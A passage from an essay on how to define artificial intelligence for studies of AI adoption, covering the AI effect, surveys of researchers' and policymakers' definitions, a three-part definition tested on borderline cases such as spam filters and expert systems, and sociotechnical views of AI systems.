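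From this Dahlke draws the third requirement for any sociotechnical definition, that it must allow for "fluidity" in what users expect of AI's autonomy. In the essay's text of 18 October 2024, Dahlke addresses this by proposing a definition in which AI "can be expected to perceive and influence its environment" with varying degrees of autonomy. This expectation is about the machine's behaviour, which fits the requirement, but Dahlke doesn't specify who holds it or when.

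Dahlke gets the advantage of consistency from McCarthy's standard and the advantage of change from Rochester's. McCarthy's standard is a person, so progress in machines doesn't affect it. People call a strong chess player intelligent today, as they did in 1956, so a strong chess program is AI on both dates. Rochester's standard is an ordinary program, so it changes as ordinary programs improve. A phone keyboard that guesses the next word surprises nobody now, but in 1955 it would have looked like the intuition Rochester was asking for. A definition can't use both standards to settle the same case unless it gives one priority.

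Even the human standard changes over time. The historian Lorraine Daston has shown that in the eighteenth century people associated complicated arithmetic with genius, and admired Gauss and Laplace for the speed of their calculations. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony then split large calculations into small sums that people with little education could do, and by the middle of the nineteenth century people saw calculation as merely mechanical. A machine that multiplied would have been a much stronger candidate for artificial intelligence under McCarthy's test in 1780 than in 1880. But this change took decades, so it is reasonable to treat the human standard as fixed in a study that covers ten or twenty years.

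Dahlke's definition is more stable than the third requirement suggests. It accepts any degree of autonomy, so a change in how much autonomy users expect can't affect whether a system counts as AI. A researcher can meet the requirement by asking users each year what they expect the system to do unprompted, and recording their answers separately from the decision about whether it is AI.

### How a technique stops being AI

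The boundary of AI often moves because a technique succeeds, which is known as the AI effect. Writers usually associate it with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, who described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. The observation is older than her book. The earliest version in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a list compiled by the American philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, dates from 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a suggestion by B. Raphael that "AI" simply labels whatever problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Rapaport adds that a problem therefore stops being AI once somebody solves it. Taken literally, Raphael's definition would always keep firms' rate of AI adoption near zero, because firms mostly buy software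 that works.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) quotes McCarthy's blunter remark, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The European Commission gives this habit some official standing when it appeals to methods in use "for many years". One of the odder examples in Rapaport's list is a 1994 newsgroup message in which a Sun Microsystems engineer wrote that windows, mice and menus had once counted as AI. A menu lists the words a computer understands, so people had seen it as a way of getting the machine to understand language.

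Chess is the standard example. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics objected that it relied on brute force. McCarthy was also disappointed because he had wanted a program that recreated human intelligence, and Deep Blue won by a method no human player could use. But the sentence on the Dartmouth mailing list concerns only behaviour, and by that standard Deep Blue was plainly AI.

Text recognition lost its status as AI more quietly. Early researchers regarded it as a core problem, but once it became reliable, engineers began to treat it as a standard component. People may reclassify a task simply because they have raised the standard, but they may also have learned something about the task. If a machine can play chess well by examining huge numbers of positions, perhaps chess never required intelligence in Kurzweil's sense, only patience and speed that people lack. On that view, the definition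 stayed the same and people corrected a mistake about chess. McCarthy's wording rules out such a correction as long as people still call good chess players intelligent.

The term "artificial intelligence" can also broaden in popular use. Some researchers avoided it during the funding slumps known as AI winters, but in this century companies have attached it to a great deal of software. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) regards grouping chess programs, recommendation systems, face matching and language models under one name as part of the marketing pitch. So a researcher can't assume that popular usage narrows steadily and correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

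### Elaine Rich and the Riemann hypothesis

The American computer scientist Elaine Rich made changing expectations part of her definition of AI. Her definition, which Ng quotes, is that AI is the field that tries to get computers to do things "at which, at the moment, people are better". Ng objects that this is centred on humans and "temporally contingent", an objection that was fairly abstract until November 2026.

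Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

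Rich's definition handles this badly both before and after 20 November. If the task is "proving the Riemann hypothesis", people weren't better than computers at it before that date, because nobody had proved it in 167 years, so using a computer to try would not have been AI. If the task is "doing research mathematics", people were better for a long time, so the attempt was AI, but each success by a machine brings the whole activity closer to no longer counting as AI. Alpöge's own account complicates the comparison further, because who was better depended on the stage of the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

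Rich could reply that her definition describes a field of study, and that a topic can still belong to a field after the field has finished with it. The smallpox vaccine is still part of medicine, though smallpox has disappeared. That is a fair reply for a textbook, but a diffusion researcher needs to classify products. Under Rich's wording, a mathematics institute that subscribed to Claude in December 2026 to write proofs would be adopting a product that had just stopped counting as AI because it worked so well.

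McCarthy's and Kurzweil's definitions cover this case, because people would certainly call a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis intelligent. Turing's test does worse, because a 17-million-line proof from one of the two hidden players would reveal which one was the machine.

Ng tries to define intelligence without reference to people or dates, as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more. A system has this ability to the extent that a chosen set of judges can't tell its examples from the originals. This definition doesn't become outdated, but Ng accepts that a minimal program for solving calculus problems would score extremely well on it. It therefore doesn't separate AI from ordinary mathematical software, which Rich at least tried to do with the phrase "at the moment".

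### Counting firms while the boundary moves

Suppose a researcher follows 100 firms. Some have software that reads invoices, some have a chatbot, and some have both. No firm ever stops using either.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with an invoice reader | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Firms with a chatbot | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Firms with both | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| **Adoption rate if both products always count as AI** | 20% | 35% | 50% |
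| **Adoption rate if only chatbots ever count** | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| **Adoption rate if invoice readers count in 2022 but not later** | 20% | 10% | 30% |

With either fixed boundary, adoption rises steadily by 30 points over four years. With the moving boundary, it halves and then triples, for a net gain of 10 points. A newspaper might report the fall in 2024 as disillusionment with AI, although every firm kept its software and some bought more.

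The fall can be split into two parts. Write A(t, b) for the adoption rate in year t under the boundary people used in year b. Then

A(2024, 2024) − A(2022, 2022) = [A(2024, 2022) − A(2022, 2022)] + [A(2024, 2024) − A(2024, 2022)]

The first bracket measures diffusion with the boundary fixed, 35 − 20 = 15 points. The second measures redefinition with the firms fixed, 10 − 35 = −25 points. They add up to the 10-point fall. If the researcher had used the 2024 boundary throughout, diffusion would have been 10 − 0 = 10 points instead of 15. Measured inflation likewise depends on whether statisticians price last year's basket of goods or this year's.

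Adding a reference date to the definition solves this problem. With a small change to Rich's wording, a system counts as AI if it does things at which people were better than any software on, say, 1 January 2000. In that year clerks were better than software at reading a crumpled invoice in an unfamiliar layout, and people wrote better letters, so both products count as AI in every year of the table. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts if the task is research mathematics, and will still count however good machines become. Because the definition uses a rule and a date rather than a list of products, it also covers products that appeared later, such as chatbots.

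The reference date has to be public because it can change which systems count as AI. With a date of 1 January 2022, the definition might exclude invoice readers because some software already read invoices as well as clerks did, and the researcher would report the second series instead of the first. The researcher also needs evidence of what software could do on that date, which is patchy for older dates. Published test results and product reviews are better evidence than memory, since people who have used a tool for ten years tend to forget what life was like without it.

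A fixed boundary also becomes less useful over time. By 2040 nearly every firm might use something that software couldn't do in 2000, and an adoption rate of 99 per cent would be little help in identifying which firms were still changing. The researcher can then move to a later date, as long as the study reports adoption under both dates for at least one year. In the example, a researcher who switched in 2024 would publish 35 per cent and 10 per cent side by side, and readers could see that the gap came from the definition.

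A technical boundary also stays fixed, because inventing better software doesn't change how an old program works. Dahlke's test of concept learning therefore needs no reference date, as long as people keep interpreting "infer concepts" the same way. A reference date is most useful to people who find that phrase too hard to apply and prefer to compare tasks.

### What researchers and policymakers meant in 2019

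In 2019, Krafft and colleagues investigated whether people really do define AI by comparison with humans. They surveyed AI researchers in May and July, recruiting mostly through international and university mailing lists. They excluded people who neither called themselves AI researchers nor published at the main conferences, which left 98 in the first survey and 86 in the second.

The first survey showed pictures and short descriptions of six products and asked how "AI-based" each was on a seven-point scale, without defining the term.

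| Product | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat that it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares a suspect's picture with jail photographs | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Only the Roomba divided the researchers much. Licence plate readers test the AI effect because they rely on text recognition, an old and reliable technique, and four in five researchers still called them AI. An earlier study of Seattle, which shared some authors with this one, found that city employees did not regard plate readers or photo comparison as AI or machine learning. So the AI effect can be strong in one group and weak in another, and a survey of managers may give a very different boundary from a survey of engineers. The descriptions may have slightly influenced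 the researchers, since the one for Siri mentioned that it adapts to each user, whereas the one for infrared cameras described only sensors and video.

The survey also invited researchers to write their own definition of AI, but only 18 did. Krafft and colleagues sorted the answers with Russell and Norvig's grid and found that 13 of them (72 per cent) used an ideal standard, such as achieving specified goals, rather than a human one. The two coders initially agreed on 56 per cent of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly have been from about 49 to 88 per cent, even if the 18 had been a random sample.

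The second survey is better evidence. It asked all its participants to choose among four published definitions, one for each cell of the grid, and to pick the most important characteristic of AI. An ideal standard was chosen by 65 per cent in the first question and 66 per cent in the second. But the definitions differed in more than their cell. Google's, which represented ideal thought, was "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", and some people may have chosen it because it was short. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and report that these samples supported the main findings.

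For policymakers, they read documents instead. They took 40 English-language documents with AI in the title from a collection of ethics guidelines kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Governments, companies and campaign groups had published them between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen of the 40 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57 per cent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. As a check that didn't depend on anyone's judgement, they searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62 per cent of the policy definitions and 28 per cent of the researchers'.

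These figures describe only 2019, and they do not fit well with Dahlke's finding that most official definitions are technical. But Dahlke looked at a handful of prominent definitions, several from laws or proposed laws, while Krafft and colleagues included company principles and advisory reports, whose writers did not need to decide borderline cases.

Krafft and colleagues thought the human comparison would lead policymakers to worry about hypothetical future machines and neglect the ones already in use. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of researchers considered economic inequality relevant to AI and 83 per cent oppression and discrimination, but only 42 per cent a threat to humanity's existence. The argument is incomplete, because a person needs some intelligence to read a number plate, so Kurzweil's definition covers plate readers as easily as imaginary robots. They also never asked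 respondents to apply a human-comparison definition to the six products. The Seattle employees are stronger evidence that officials overlook existing systems. In 2019 it was reasonable to treat machines that converse like people as a matter for the future, but it no longer is.

They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition instead. They liked it partly because the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD later removed, made clear that AI's goals belong to people.

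### Forty-five definitions, and the people who don't write any

In *Hey Alexa, why are you called intelligent?* (2023), Caluori analysed a random sample of 45 definitions from various sources. The criteria fell into five groups: whether the system learns, how much it resembles a human, whether it has something like a mind, how complex a problem it solves, and how successful it is. Caluori found no consensus on which of these matter or on how a system has to meet them. The choice of criteria was strongly related to the medium of publication, but country, scientific field and the author's gender made no detectable difference. With only 45 definitions, a modest effect of country or field could easily have been missed. The link with the medium is plausible, since newspaper writers and people drafting standards have different readers to satisfy.

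The AI effect can change how people judge two of the five criteria, complexity and success. A problem seems less complex once an inexpensive program solves it, and people may demand more of a machine before they call it successful.

Specialists still disagree about whether to define AI by comparison with humans. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* reports wide agreement that AI aims at computers that work as human minds do, which is hard to reconcile with the two thirds of researchers who chose an ideal standard in 2019. *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics* reports a 2025 Delphi survey, which polls experts in rounds. Participants wanted to drop words such as "reasoning" and "deciding" because they made machines sound human, but only about half of the 63 participants in the second round backed that change, while 81 per cent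 wanted a shorter definition. The resulting definition refers to "complex algorithms or neural networks", so readers still have to decide what is complex. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, another 2025 health study, kept the older approach and defined AI as technology that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, with Google Translate and ChatGPT as examples.

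People outside the field rarely have a definition of AI ready. In a representative British survey that Krafft and colleagues cite, 85 per cent had heard of AI. Of the 622 people who described it, 261 mentioned computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions, and 155 more or less equated it with robots. Someone who pictures a robot may not count a spam filter as AI.

Health workers gave vaguer answers. *Allied Health Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* collected 220 descriptions from 210 people. Of these, 44 per cent amounted to "computers with intelligence", which repeats the name. Another 36 per cent described technology in general, for instance "computer programs", which would also cover ordinary office computers. Only 11 per cent mentioned human-like qualities, and 4 per cent mentioned robots.

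ChatGPT has since given people a new example to think of. *Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students*, published in 2026, examined the students' definitions of AI that had been marked incorrect. Some students described AI as software or a robot, others as a vast database or an improved search engine, and some named ChatGPT. Marking these answers wrong assumes there is a correct definition, which Caluori's 45 authors would have struggled to agree on. The students who named ChatGPT show how people can narrow the definition of AI to one famous product. Someone who thinks of AI that way could truthfully report using none, even when a plate reader lets them into the hospital car park.

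## The three-part definition applied to borderline cases

Dahlke's definition has a researcher check how a system like that plate reader works, what people want it for, and what they expect of it. Eight less obvious cases test the definition. For each, the technical question is whether the system formed categories or features from data. The purpose question is whether its users want it to do work in their place or help them think. The expectation question needs a threshold, because Dahlke's wording accepts any degree of autonomy. Based on Rochester's complaint about ordinary programs, the threshold here is whether users expect the system to guess or act by itself, rather than only carry out instructions. A system is AI if it meets all three parts.

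| Case | Technical part | Purpose part | Expectation part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No: engineers built in every operation | Yes: it does sums for people | No: users expect it to obey the keys | Not AI |
| Regression in a spreadsheet | No: the user chose the variables | Yes: it helps a shopkeeper plan | No: users expect the result of a formula | Not AI |
| Rule-based medical expert system | No: doctors supplied the concepts and rules | Yes: it helps with a diagnosis | Yes: users expect a suggestion that nobody typed in | Not AI |
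| Minimax chess program | No: a programmer wrote the scoring formula | Depends: yes for studying a game, no for a casual match | Yes: players expect moves they did not foresee | Not AI |
| Spam filter (a neural network) | Yes: it built its features from labelled emails | Yes: it sorts mail in the user's place | Yes: users expect it to move messages unasked | AI |
| General chatbot used for company | Yes: it built its features from text | No: the user wants company | Yes: users expect replies that nobody wrote | Not AI |
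| Agent that completes software tasks alone | Yes: it runs on the same kind of model as the chatbot | Yes: it does a programmer's work | Yes: users expect it to choose its own steps | AI |
| Service sold as AI but performed by people | No: people do the work | Yes: customers want a machine to save them effort | Yes: customers expect it to act by itself | Not AI |

Two of these verdicts are hard to accept. Researchers have called expert systems AI for decades, and it would be odd to say that a chatbot stops being AI when a lonely person talks to it, because chatbots are now the public's main example of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 per cent of American adults surveyed in February mentioned chatbots when asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Robots and science fiction came next, at 8 per cent.

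The European Commission's guidelines classify the spam filter, the chess program and the spreadsheet as the table does. They would cover the chatbot regardless of what its user wanted. They also include early medical expert systems, though lawyers writing for Data Protection Report found the reason for this unclear.

The spam filter meets the expectation part of the definition only because that part concerns autonomy. People expect a filter to move messages without asking, but many don't know that it uses AI. When Pew Research Center (2023) tested Americans on six everyday uses of AI, they recognised the spam filter least often, at 51 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for customer service chatbots and 62 per cent for security cameras that identify faces. If the question were whether users expect the system to *be* AI, about half would say no for the filter, and its status would depend on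 public knowledge.

The service performed by people resembles Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that he told investors AI made the purchases, when hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025).

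If the allegations are true, Nate would mislead an adoption survey in two ways. Its customers would have wrongly reported using AI. A manager could have correctly answered that the company had AI, since Nate had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, according to the indictment, but that technology wasn't making the purchases.

### Removing one part at a time

The table below shows how dropping each part of the definition in turn changes which systems qualify. A system has to meet only the two remaining parts.

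| Case | All three parts | Without the technical part | Without the purpose part | Without the expectation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Regression in a spreadsheet | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Medical expert system | Not AI | AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Minimax chess program | Not AI | Depends on use | Not AI | Not AI |
| Spam filter | AI | AI | AI | AI |
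| Chatbot used for company | Not AI | Not AI | AI | Not AI |
| Software agent | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Service performed by people | Not AI | AI | Not AI | Not AI |

Without the technical part of the definition, the service performed by people would count as AI, because its customers want what AI offers and believe they are getting it. Purposes and expectations alone can't show whether people have been deceived about how something works. The expert system would also count as AI, which most researchers would welcome. The chess program would count for a player who uses it to study, but not for one who wants a quick game.

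Removing the purpose part changes only the verdict on the chatbot, and improves it. The definition then gives the same eight verdicts as the technical part alone.

The expectation part excludes the calculator and the regression, but the technical part already excludes both, so removing the expectation part would change none of the classifications. The expectation part would matter for other cases, such as the many cameras that use a neural network to find faces and focus on them. A photographer who has owned such cameras for years may expect only that they focus. The camera would then fail this part, though it passes the other two. Because of this AI effect, cameras would gradually drop out of the data.

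### What the purpose part can do

The purpose part excludes no ordinary software among the eight cases, since even the calculator passes it. Other broad criteria have the same weakness. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that a toaster meets Russell and Norvig's criterion of doing the "right thing" whenever it toasts bread properly.

Some software fails the purpose part. Nobody wants a screensaver for work or thinking, but a screensaver also forms no concepts, so the technical part already excludes it. The purpose part would improve the definition only if it correctly excluded some programs that learn from data. The obvious candidates are companion chatbots, game characters trained by machine learning, and image generators used for jokes, but a study of how AI spreads should count all of them.

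The purpose part of the definition is more useful after the researcher has decided what counts as AI, because it helps in choosing what to measure. The researcher would measure minutes saved and real messages lost for a spam filter, and the share of tasks that nobody had to redo for a software agent. For a chatbot that keeps someone company, minutes saved would be meaningless, so the researcher would ask whether the person felt less lonely or saw friends less often. A manager could supply the figures for the software agent, but only the chatbot's user could say whether they felt less lonely.

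### Does "infer concepts" shut out expert systems?

The technical part decides nearly all the borderline cases, and its results depend on the words "infer concepts", by which Dahlke means concept learning. Dahlke doesn't define concept learning, but the term has an established meaning in machine learning. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's textbook, defines it as inferring a function with yes-or-no outputs from examples of its inputs and outputs.

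Mitchell's example is a program that learns which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. It has records of four days, each described by six attributes: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. An algorithm called Find-S starts from the narrowest possible rule, which no day satisfies, and loosens it just enough to include each day when Aldo enjoyed the sport.

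1. Aldo enjoys a day that is sunny and warm, with normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and an unchanging forecast. The rule becomes exactly that description.
2. Aldo enjoys another day that differs only in its high humidity, so the program drops humidity from the rule.
3. Aldo doesn't enjoy a cold, rainy day. Find-S ignores bad days, so the rule stays the same.
4. Aldo enjoys a sunny, warm, windy day with cool water and a changing forecast. The program drops water and forecast.

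The rule that remains is "sunny, warm and windy". Suppose that Aldo instead tells a friend, "I like it when it's sunny, warm and windy," and the friend types that into a program. The two programs give the same answer for every future day, but only the first has learned a concept. The friend's program is a small expert system. Dahlke's phrase, in its textbook sense, therefore excludes expert systems because of where their rules came from. This conflicts with the essay's own description of expert systems as a common application of symbolic AI, the branch that works with logic and stored knowledge.

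The textbook meaning also conflicts with Dahlke's contrast between learning concepts and fitting a model that a person specified. A person chose Aldo's six attributes and the form of the rule, leaving 973 possible rules for the program to choose from. This is model fitting by Dahlke's contrast, but it is the textbook's standard example of concept learning. Similarly, a simple spam filter might count words from a list that a person wrote and learn a weight for each one. It passes Mitchell's test because it learns a yes-or-no function from labelled emails, but it fails Dahlke's because it creates no features. Mitchell's test also gives a strange result for the shop's forecasts. A program that learns whether next week's orders will exceed 5,000 has learned a concept, but one that learns how many orders to expect has not, because its output is a number.

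Psychologists used the term "concept learning" before computer scientists did. According to the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Concept Learning*, it originally referred to people's ability to learn categories of objects and recognise new instances of them. A medical expert system can recognise a new case of pneumonia, but doctors gave it the category. If "infer concepts" is read generously to cover recognition alone, the expert system would qualify, but so would a payroll program that recognises which hours are overtime.

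Dahlke could include expert systems by adding a few words, such as "or apply concepts that experts have encoded". The definition would then need a rule to separate them from payroll software, and the European Commission's trouble with chess and regression suggests that a good one is hard to write. Researchers who study the spread of AI can decide whether to count expert systems based on their research question. If a hospital replaces a rule-based diagnostic program with a neural network that does the same job, it has adopted AI for the first time if expert systems don't count, but has only upgraded its AI if they do. Treating the change as a first adoption suits a study of what neural networks have changed since the 2010s, while treating it as an upgrade suits a history of computers in medicine.

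### A definition for communication research

Social scientists in other fields also need a shared definition. For communication research, *A Scholarly Definition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gil de Zúñiga, Goyanes and Durotoye, 2024) defines AI as the real-world capability of machines or other artificial entities to perform, solve tasks, communicate, interact and act logically "as it occurs with biological humans". Gil de Zúñiga told McVerry (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence defined the same way across disciplines?*, that they proposed it because researchers often wrote definitions to fit one paper. The new definition is deliberately broad so that it can work in any discipline and still apply as the technology changes.

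The results depend on whether a machine needs all the listed abilities or only one. If one is enough, every machine among the eight cases is AI, including the calculator, which performs a task as people do. If a machine needs all of them, the chatbot and the software agent are AI, but the spam filter isn't because it doesn't communicate. The service performed by people isn't AI on either reading because its contractors aren't machines. The chatbot counts as AI regardless of its user's purpose, because the definition doesn't mention purpose.

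*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) judges existing definitions by whether they are over-inclusive, under-inclusive or vague, and finds most of them highly over-inclusive and vague. Its author admits that such judgements are subjective. By this standard, Dahlke's definition is under-inclusive because it excludes the expert system and the companion chatbot. The broad reading of Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues' definition is over-inclusive because a diffusion researcher who used it would count almost every firm as having adopted AI by the time it bought calculators.

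Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues handle autonomy better, treating it as a scale based on how much human input, interaction or supervision a system gets. They propose another scale for performance. A researcher could place the calculator near the bottom of the autonomy scale and the software agent near the top without deciding whether either is AI. Recording these positions each year would also allow for the changing expectations that Dahlke wants a definition to accommodate.

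The performance scale is less convincing because its three levels (performing tasks, taking decisions and making predictions) look more like kinds of output than degrees of ability. If they are ranked from lowest to highest, the spreadsheet regression reaches the top level because it predicts orders, while a robot that assembles a car stays at the bottom.

Many communication researchers study AI without defining it. In *Types, methods, and evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) in public communication research*, Lock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 empirical studies published up to the end of 2022 and found that only 11 explicitly defined AI. Some of the others just listed examples. A study of "chatbots" or "deepfakes" can perhaps do without a definition of AI because readers know roughly what those terms cover. But 73 of the studies were about AI in general, so at least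 62 of these did not explicitly define it. The review covers only studies published before Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues proposed their definition, so it can't show whether their proposal has helped.

### Five choices to state, and then to vary

A researcher can count AI users without a definition that everyone accepts. The difficulties with the eight cases come down to a few choices, which the researcher can make openly.

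1. State which techniques count, and name the awkward ones, such as regression, expert systems and search programs for chess. "Infer concepts" is too ambiguous to settle them.
2. State which purposes count. "Any purpose" is a legitimate answer, and it keeps the companion chatbot in.
3. State a reference date, so that the boundary stays fixed.
4. State the unit counted, for example firms, workers or tasks. A count of Nate's customers would have found many AI users, while a count of its purchases would have found almost none made by AI.
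5. State the least use that counts, such as one use in the past year or use every week.

The researcher then changes one choice at a time and reports the new figure. Suppose 100 firms have 10 workers each. In 20 firms, the only candidate for AI is a neural-network spam filter, which all the workers use every day. Another 10 have only an expert system, which two workers in each firm use weekly. In each of 15 firms, four workers use a chatbot for their jobs every week, and in each of 5 firms, four night-shift workers talk to one every week for companionship. In each of 10 firms, one worker tried a chatbot once last year. The other 40 firms have no candidate for AI.

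The researcher first counts firms that use, every week and for any purpose, a system that learned its features from data and does something people did better than any software on 1 January 2000. The adoption rate is 40 per cent, made up of 20 firms that use spam filters and 20 that use chatbots. The researcher also considers 2022 as the date, assuming that by then software could sort spam as well as people but could not yet hold a conversation as well.

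| Choice | Starting point | Alternative | Adoption rate with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Features learned from data | Expert systems as well | 50% |
| Purposes | Any | Work only | 35% |
| Reference date | 1 January 2000 | 1 January 2022 | 20% |
| Unit | Firms | Workers | 28% |
| Least use | Weekly | Once in the past year | 50% |

In this example, the reference date matters most and the purpose matters least. If the data had more companion chatbots and fewer spam filters, the order would be reversed, so the researcher has to repeat the exercise for each dataset.

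Changing one choice at a time can hide how the choices work together. Moving the reference date to 2022 halves the adoption rate among firms, from 40 to 20 per cent, but cuts it by more than two thirds among workers, from 28 to 8 per cent, because everyone in a firm uses the spam filter but only some people use the chatbot. The researcher should also report the widest and narrowest combinations. The rate is 60 per cent for firms that have used any of these systems even once, for any purpose, and 6 per cent for workers who use a chatbot weekly for their jobs. If the researcher also publishes the anonymised answers, someone who disagrees about expert systems can recount the firms without running another survey.

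## Two rival proposals: widen the system or drop the term

Critics dispute two assumptions behind the five choices for counting AI users: that AI is a kind of program and that the term is worth keeping. Some philosophers and anthropologists think that defining AI as a program with a purpose is still too narrow, because what acts in the world is an arrangement of devices, people, rules and institutions. Other critics think that "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, and would replace it with more specific terms.

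### People and rules inside the system

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) distinguish computational artefacts from AI systems. A computational artefact is a program or a device that runs one. An AI system consists of such artefacts together with people and social arrangements. The people include the researchers, whoever decides to launch the system, and the staff who monitor, maintain and intervene in it.

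Johnson and Verdicchio, like Dahlke, start from the premise that AI always performs tasks that serve human purposes. They conclude that AI can be understood only as part of what people are doing. Dahlke instead adds a clause about purpose to the definition, which leaves out the staff and the rules. Johnson and Verdicchio call overlooking the people "sociotechnical blindness". For example, a bank customer who complains that an algorithm refused a loan may be overlooking the manager who chose the cut-off score and the rule that stops a clerk from changing it.

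They also blame the word "autonomy", which suggests to the public that a machine is out of human control. In their account, an artefact is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its actions while running, based on the conditions around it and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help but isn't autonomous, because its programmer fixed every step in advance. A share-trading program that finds two equally good companies is more autonomous if it picks the older one than if it asks its owner which to buy.

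This makes Dahlke's phrase "varying degrees of autonomy" somewhat more specific. It doesn't help much in deciding what counts as AI, because a garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer, and neither has to learn anything. Johnson and Verdicchio also wrote partly to calm public fear of uncontrollable machines, but their vocabulary can't do that by itself. Listing the people around a system shows who is responsible for it, but those people may still be unable to control it.

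Philosophers of technology have described the parts of such a system in more detail. Any sociotechnical system, such as an airport, has technical artefacts, people and institutions, meaning the rules people expect one another to follow. An AI system also has artificial agents, which act and adapt by themselves, and technical norms, which are rules in computer code. In a welfare office, an institution might be the rule that a clerk must read every file a fraud-detection program flags before stopping a payment. A busy clerk can break that rule. A technical norm might prevent the software from sending a stop order until somebody has opened the file. The clerk can't get round that, but can still open the file without reading it.

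Artificial agents also make the system less stable than an airport's baggage belts. Suppose the designers built the fraud program to treat all claimants alike, but it keeps learning from the clerks' decisions. It might start flagging the kinds of people the clerks already distrust. An auditor who checked only the original design would miss the change.

### A text message to a guardian

Anthropologists have reached a similar view. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) calls AI a "technosocial system" because people's values and assumptions shape how they imagine, design and use it. One of its cases is a Saudi government app that texted male guardians about women's movements. At the time, a Saudi woman could not travel abroad without the signed consent of a guardian, such as her husband, father or adult son, and the government wanted the app to replace the paper consent form. The journalist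 Safa Alahmad complained that Big Brother would now "snitch" to her guardian whenever she left the country.

A definition of the machine explains very little of this. The program only needs to register a journey, look up a telephone number and send a message. It forms no concepts, so it isn't AI under Dahlke's definition. If the ministry had added cameras that recognised travellers' faces, Dahlke's definition would cover the system, and the purpose clause would be satisfied because the cameras did a border official's work. That classification still wouldn't explain Alahmad's anger.

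The rule behind the app explains the anger. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom break rules into five parts: whom the rule covers, whether it permits, requires or forbids something, the action, the conditions, and the penalty. Here the rule forbade women to travel abroad without a guardian's consent, and officials could stop those who tried. The same program would be a convenience for people with anxious parents if travellers could choose who received the message. If the government scrapped the program but kept the rule, the yellow slip would still keep some women at home. Most of the harm therefore comes from the rule, though the program makes it easier to enforce and notifies the guardian of each journey.

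Two results of the app are not visible in its code. Hagerty and Rubinov add that it predictably enforced the status quo and that, surprisingly, women found ways to protest against it, some of them on Twitter.

The choice of case does show a weakness in their evidence. Their team reviewed more than 800 articles and books in over a dozen languages and found little systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere, so they also drew on neighbouring technologies such as mobile phones, social media and CCTV. Their conclusion that AI will affect societies differently is plausible, but in 2019 it rested largely on the effects of other technologies. Their material on Japan shows the risk of guessing how a society will respond from its culture alone. Some scholars trace Japanese acceptance of robots to Shinto, which recognises spirits in all beings, yet most Japanese families have been rather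 unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

Explaining what a technology does is also different from defining it. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a cholera epidemic in an indigenous community in Venezuela, where scores of people died of a treatable disease because the health ministry failed to respond adequately. An explanation of those deaths has to mention the ministry, but doctors don't include it in their definition of cholera. Likewise, an explanation of why welfare software ruined a family has to mention the clerks and the appeals process, but "AI" can still refer to the software alone.

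Johnson and Verdicchio partly avoid this objection by keeping a separate name for the artefact. But they call the whole arrangement an "AI system", which is unfortunate because the EU's AI Act uses that term for something machine-based, and Sun and colleagues use it for a model with its interface and configuration.

### What a diffusion study would count

Suppose ten welfare offices buy the same fraud-detection program. They differ in what happens after it flags a claim.

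| After the program flags a claim | Offices in the first year | Offices in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads the file before anyone acts | 6 | 2 |
| Payment stops until the claimant proves the claim is correct | 3 | 7 |
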